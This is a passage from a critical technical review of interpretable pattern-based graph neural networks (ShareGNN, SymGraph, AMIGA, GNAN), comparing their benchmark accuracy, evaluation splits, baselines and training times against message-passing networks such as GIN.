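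Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues designed AMIGA's interaction term as a product partly because people can keep only a few things in mind at once. They cite research on short-term memory but do not report testing the model with readers. They also disclose that OpenAI's Codex, an AI programming assistant, helped them interpret the model's outputs and present the explanations, which they then checked. The worked molecule therefore does not show how easily an unaided person can read the model, although Codex's help does not make the interpretation wrong.

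A useful experiment would test whether chemists make the mistakes described above. They could be shown a molecule and a model's weights, and asked to predict whether adding a particular bond would raise or lower the model's score. For a model in which a certain pattern is a suppressor, they could say whether molecules with that pattern are more often mutagenic. They could also look for a fault that the researchers had planted in the training data, such as a harmless element that occurs only in mutagenic molecules. Comparing their answers with those of chemists who saw only a highlighted subgraph would show whether readable weights lead to better judgements or just more confident ones.

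## Accuracy compared with message-passing networks

Several pattern-based models now predict more accurately than ordinary message-passing networks, but on molecules, most of the models that do so cannot be read in full. The table gives results from three 2026 papers for Mutagenicity and for NCI1, whose classes reflect anticancer activity. Each paper uses a separately trained GIN, so only comparisons within a row are reliable. AUROC is the chance that a random molecule of one class gets a higher score than a random molecule of the other, and random guessing gives 0.5.

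| Model | Experiment by | Measure | Mutagenicity | GIN | NCI1 | GIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShareGNN | Seiffarth | Accuracy | 83.2% | 81.7% | 85.4% | 80.3% |
| SymGraph, forest | Geng and colleagues | Accuracy | 84.8% | 83.0% | 84.7% | 81.2% |
| SymGraph, single tree | Geng and colleagues | Accuracy | 81.4% | 83.0% | 76.8% | 81.2% |
| LogiX-GIN | Geng and colleagues | Accuracy | 79.0% | 83.0% | 77.6% | 81.2% |
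| KerGNN | Geng and colleagues | Accuracy | 72.2% | 83.0% | 67.4% | 81.2% |
| AMIGA | Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues | AUROC | 0.828 | 0.868 | 0.768 | 0.868 |
| GNAN | Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues | AUROC | 0.751 | 0.868 | 0.651 | 0.868 |

Only ShareGNN and SymGraph's forest score higher than GIN. ShareGNN has 389,263 weights in its NCI1 version, and the forest has no single rule to read. With patience, a person could read all of SymGraph's single tree or AMIGA's curves, but both models score lower than GIN. On these two datasets, using a fully readable model therefore lowers accuracy by 1.6 to 4.4 points, or AUROC by 0.04 to 0.10.

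SymGraph gives the cleanest comparison, because the tree and the forest use the same predicates and differ only in the final step. Geng and colleagues report that SymGraph beats LogiX-GIN by about 6 points on average, but that figure is for the forest. On the same four real datasets, the single tree beats LogiX-GIN by an average of 1.1 points and is slightly behind it on NCI1. The tree also trails GIN on five of six molecular datasets, by 0.6 to 5.8 points, but is ahead on proteins (72.9% against 68.5%) and on the IMDB-BINARY social networks (74.5% against 69.5%).

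AMIGA performs worse than GIN on seven of the eight real datasets that Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues tried. The exception, PTC-MR, has only 52 test molecules, and no model did much better than guessing on it. AMIGA has a large lead on BA-Reg 1, but that dataset consists of artificial graphs with planted house-shaped subgraphs, which suit AMIGA perfectly. Its worst result is on polarisability, a measure of how easily an electric field distorts a molecule's electrons, where its error is 3.35 and GIN's is 0.44. One likely reason is that polarisability grows with the size of the molecule, and AMIGA has no direct term for size.

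ShareGNN does less well on ZINC, where the task is to predict a number. With 12,000 molecules its average error is 0.107, compared with 0.163 for GIN and 0.070 to 0.075 for the three best networks in Seiffarth's comparison. With 250,000 molecules its error is 0.024, closer to the best network's 0.020. Seiffarth attributes the remaining difference to chemical knowledge built into the competitors, such as detailed bond encodings, and notes that Bouritsas and colleagues' network, which also relies on cycle counts, scores about the same as ShareGNN (0.101). The ZINC model's many heads and final perceptron remove most of its readability, and it is still less accurate than the best networks.

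### Three verdicts on GNAN

Bechler-Speicher and colleagues describe the accuracy of their model, GNAN, as on par with that of black-box networks. In their tests, it came first or second among seven models on 9 of 13 tasks. On Mutagenicity it scored 72.2%, ahead of GIN's 69.4% and just behind a graph transformer's 73.1%. On NCI1 it scored 76.9%, below GIN's 80.0%.

Other researchers got very different results on Mutagenicity:

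| Experiment by | Measure | GNAN | GIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bechler-Speicher and colleagues | Accuracy | 72.2% | 69.4% |
| Geng and colleagues | Accuracy | 55.4% | 83.0% |
| Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues | AUROC | 0.751 | 0.868 |
| Seiffarth | Accuracy | Not tested | 81.7% |

The 55.4% comes from a failed training run and shouldn't count against the model. Geng and colleagues report in their appendix that the training loss never converged, and that GNAN's developers could not supply the original settings but confirmed that the released code is numerically sensitive. Their GNAN score for BBBP, the data on entry to the brain, is 23.5%, with no variation between runs. Since there are two classes, reversing every answer would have given 76.5%. A model produces results like these when it gives every molecule the same class, not when it has learned something. The main table lists these numbers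 beside the others without a warning.

The parity claim has a different weakness in its low GIN score of 69.4%. Two other groups scored 12 to 14 points higher with the same architecture on the same dataset. If GNAN's 72.2% is about right, it is roughly 10 points behind a well-trained GIN. The NCI1 comparison is more trustworthy, since all the papers put GIN between 80.0% and 81.2%. GIN's average error on the dipole moments of small molecules also varies between papers. It is 2.60 in Bechler-Speicher and colleagues' table and 0.53 in Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues', so either the units differ or the training went much better in one case.

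Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues also trained AMIGA with only its feature term, which adds up one value per atom and ignores all bonds. This reduced model reached an AUROC of 0.755 on Mutagenicity and 0.642 on NCI1, practically the same as GNAN's 0.751 and 0.651. In these runs, GNAN's distance curve therefore added almost nothing to a count of the elements. GNAN did better on proteins, where it had the highest AUROC of all six models (0.821, against 0.811 for GIN and 0.733 for AMIGA).

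### Splits, settings and scores

Two of the papers report accuracy and one reports AUROC, and neither measure can be converted into the other. AUROC depends only on how a model ranks the molecules. A model that ranks them perfectly but sets its threshold too high could have an AUROC of 1 and still misclassify half the molecules.

The papers also divide the data differently. Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues use five random divisions, each with 70% of the graphs for training, 15% for choosing settings and 15% for testing. Geng and colleagues train SymGraph on 80% and test it on 20%, while some of the competing methods are evaluated on an earlier division into 80%, 10% and 10%. Those methods' test sets are half as large, which makes their scores noisier, though Geng and colleagues call the comparison fair because every method trains on 80%.

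Seiffarth mostly follows a stricter procedure, which Federico Errica and colleagues published in 2020 because researchers were comparing networks that they had tuned and tested in incompatible ways:

1. Divide the graphs into ten fixed parts, or folds. Each fold serves once as the test set.
2. Set aside part of the remaining graphs for validation and train on the rest.
3. Use only the validation graphs to choose the settings and to decide when to stop training.
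4. Measure accuracy on the test fold, repeat the training from several random starting points, and average the results.

Many papers instead follow an older practice from Xu and colleagues' work on GIN. They use no validation set, try a range of settings, and report the one with the best average accuracy on the test folds, which favours settings that scored well by chance. If 100 equally good settings had scores that varied by chance with a standard deviation of half a percentage point, the highest-scoring one would look about 1.25 points better than it is.

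Seiffarth evaluated ShareGNN both ways:

| Dataset | Settings chosen on validation data | Settings chosen on test data |
|---|---|---|
| NCI1 | 85.4% | 86.1% |
| NCI109 | 85.3% | 86.8% |
| IMDB-BINARY | 75.9% | 77.7% |
| IMDB-MULTI | 51.1% | 53.1% |

Some of the gain may come from the extra training data available when no validation set is held out. Still, the model is the same, and the difference of 0.7 to 2 points is as large as many of the improvements that papers report.

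Seiffarth's stricter version still lets the test data slightly influence the choice of settings. Errica and colleagues choose the settings separately for each fold, but Seiffarth chooses one configuration by its average validation accuracy over all ten folds, and every validation graph is a test graph in some other fold. This probably matters much less than choosing on test accuracy directly.

### What simple baselines reach

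A model can show the value of structure only on a dataset where structure matters. Seiffarth's 2024 experiments include a baseline that classifies graphs from simple label counts, ignoring how the nodes are connected, and the 2011 Weisfeiler-Leman subtree kernel. The table adds ShareGNN's 2026 results, which come from nearly the same procedure.

| Dataset | Label counts | Kernel | GIN | RuleGNN | ShareGNN |
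|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCI1 | 69.2% | 85.2% | 80.0% | 82.8% | 85.4% |
| NCI109 | 68.4% | 85.0% | 79.7% | 83.2% | 85.3% |
| Mutagenicity | 74.8% | 83.8% | 81.9% | 81.5% | 83.2% |
| DHFR | 71.8% | 83.5% | 79.1% | 84.3% | 80.9% |
| IMDB-BINARY | 71.9% | 71.8% | 71.2% | 75.4% | 75.9% |
| IMDB-MULTI | 47.7% | 51.9% | 48.5% | 52.0% | 51.1% |

Structure clearly helps on the molecule datasets, where GIN scores 7 to 11 points higher than the label-count baseline. In the social networks, all nodes have the same label, so the baseline can use little besides the network's size, yet it still matches GIN on IMDB-BINARY. Explaining GIN's predictions on that dataset would therefore mean explaining a model that may have learned little more than size.

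On Mutagenicity, where results are disputed, the baseline's 74.8% is higher than every score in Bechler-Speicher and colleagues' table, including those of six black-box networks. The data splits differ, but that is unlikely to explain why networks with access to every bond did worse than a count of atoms. Similar scores at that level don't show how much accuracy a model loses by being readable.

The kernel beats GIN on every dataset in the table, by 5 points on NCI1, and matches or beats ShareGNN on all but IMDB-BINARY. The main comparison in Seiffarth's 2026 paper omits it because that table lists only neural networks. The kernel appears instead in an appendix table that uses the older procedure. On NCI1, this fifteen-year-old method was already within 0.2 points of ShareGNN, but the main table makes ShareGNN look like an improvement of several points on the state of the art.

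Fingerprints are another old approach that needs little compute. A fingerprint is a fixed list of numbers that a program computes from a molecule before any learning. *Molecular Topological Profile (MOLTOP)* combines simple counts of atoms and bonds with a few measures of how the bonds are arranged, then classifies the molecules with a random forest. This method is competitive with modern graph networks on standard molecular benchmarks. SymGraph's approach is much like this one, with a forest that works on counts of predicates.

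Bechler-Speicher and colleagues similarly conclude that some of these problems are simpler than people assumed, because earlier work found that even linear graph networks are accurate on many real datasets. They also cite their own finding that common networks tend to overfit to the graph when its structure is uninformative. In Seiffarth's table, their proposed correction, R-COV, raised a graph transformer's accuracy from 80.5% to 83.1% on NCI1 and from 73.1% to 76.1% on IMDB-BINARY, where it matches ShareGNN. Part of the apparent advantage of pattern weights may therefore come from poor regularisation in the message-passing networks they are compared with.

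### The same labels as input features

ShareGNN receives structural labels that ordinary networks do not, such as Weisfeiler-Leman colours or counts of triangles, so its higher accuracy might come from this extra information rather than from how it attaches weights. To check, Seiffarth gave four message-passing networks the labels from the best ShareGNN for each dataset as additional input features. GraphSAGE, one of the four, treats a node's own vector separately from its neighbours'. GAT and GATv2 are versions of the graph attention network. In each cell below, the second figure is the original accuracy plus the change Seiffarth reports.

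| Network | NCI1 | DHFR | IMDB-BINARY | IMDB-MULTI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphSAGE | 79.0 → 79.4% | 79.8 → 82.1% | 70.2 → 69.1% | 47.8 → 45.9% |
| GIN | 80.3 → 77.5% | 80.0 → 80.4% | 67.3 → 70.7% | 44.9 → 47.9% |
| GAT | 76.1 → 75.0% | 78.4 → 78.0% | 68.0 → 68.9% | 47.8 → 47.1% |
| GATv2 | 80.4 → 80.6% | 78.3 → 77.4% | 69.8 → 69.8% | 48.0 → 47.5% |
| ShareGNN (for comparison) | 85.4% | 80.9% | 75.9% | 51.1% |

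In 15 of the 16 cases, the message-passing network is less accurate than ShareGNN, often by 5 points or more. Seiffarth writes that ShareGNN wins consistently, but GraphSAGE beats it on DHFR by 1.2 points. DHFR has 756 molecules, so that difference is about one molecule in each test fold of about 76.

GIN's gains on the two social datasets probably reflect a poor starting point rather than a benefit from the labels. In the 2024 version of the same experiment, Seiffarth found that GIN's accuracy on IMDB-BINARY went from 71.2% without the labels to 70.9% with them. The two experiments report almost the same accuracy with the labels but differ by 4 points without them.

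So the extra information alone does not explain ShareGNN's lead. But the experiment changes several things at once, so it does not establish that weights belong on pairs of labelled nodes, which is more or less Seiffarth's conclusion. ShareGNN can connect atoms up to six bonds apart in one step, and the other networks did not receive the distances. When its reach was cut to one bond, ShareGNN scored 82.9% on NCI1, and its lead over GIN was about half as large. Seiffarth also chose the labels by testing 100 combinations on ShareGNN, and a different choice might have suited GIN better. Finally, a structural label is an arbitrary name, and the paper does not specify how the networks received it. If label 2,000 enters as the number 2,000, a network will treat it as nearly the same as label 1,999, which can stand for a completely different neighbourhood.

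The kernel reaches 85.2% on NCI1 using only a weighted sum of label counts, with no weights on pairs of nodes and no distances. Like ShareGNN, it gives every label its own weight, whereas a message-passing network has to learn the effect of each label through layers that all the labels share. This suggests a more modest conclusion, that the gain on molecules seems to come from giving each structural label its own weight. I would want to see the same labels in a plain linear classifier before crediting the pair weights with any of the accuracy on NCI1.

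### Training time and hardware

Pattern-based models tend to train quickly, but the size of the speedup depends on the baseline and on what the comparison leaves out. SymGraph takes about 350 seconds to train on Mutagenicity using a CPU. Geng and colleagues claim speedups of 10 to 100 times. The results against LogiX-GIN, which ran on an RTX 5090 GPU, fall within that range, at 21 times on Mutagenicity and 42 times on NCI1. The speedup over GIN is only 3 to 4 times.

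Even that smaller factor depends on the stopping rule. Geng and colleagues trained their GIN on Mutagenicity for 1,310 seconds, allowing up to 3,000 passes through the data and stopping after 200 without progress on the training set. Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues trained theirs in 60 seconds, allowing up to 500 passes and stopping after 50 without progress on the validation set. SymGraph would look slow compared with the 60-second GIN, though different hardware may explain some of the gap between the two GIN times.

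AMIGA is faster still, taking 19 seconds on Mutagenicity and 240 seconds on polarisability, where GIN took 2,688. These times exclude the motif search. For Mutagenicity, counting the candidate patterns in the 500 randomised copies would take about 74 seconds if each copy takes as long as the original graphs. Producing the copies also requires about 2.8 billion attempted edge swaps. The search runs once per training set, so its running time matters little if someone trains many models on the same data.

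ShareGNN is slow per pass but needs few passes. On NCI1, a pass takes 13.7 seconds on a 16-core processor, compared with 2.9 seconds for GIN. ShareGNN reaches its best validation accuracy after about 6 passes, or 82 seconds, while GIN needs 145 passes, or 420 seconds. ShareGNN then runs for another 25 passes before it stops, which brings its total to about 425 seconds. The same calculation gives half an hour for NCI109, whose model has almost a million weights. Preparing the distances and labels adds less than a minute for each of the four sets of molecules in the classification tests, but about 27 minutes for the larger version of ZINC. For IMDB-MULTI, computing every kind of label in the search also took 27 minutes, and Seiffarth then had to train and validate a model for each of 396 combinations of labels.
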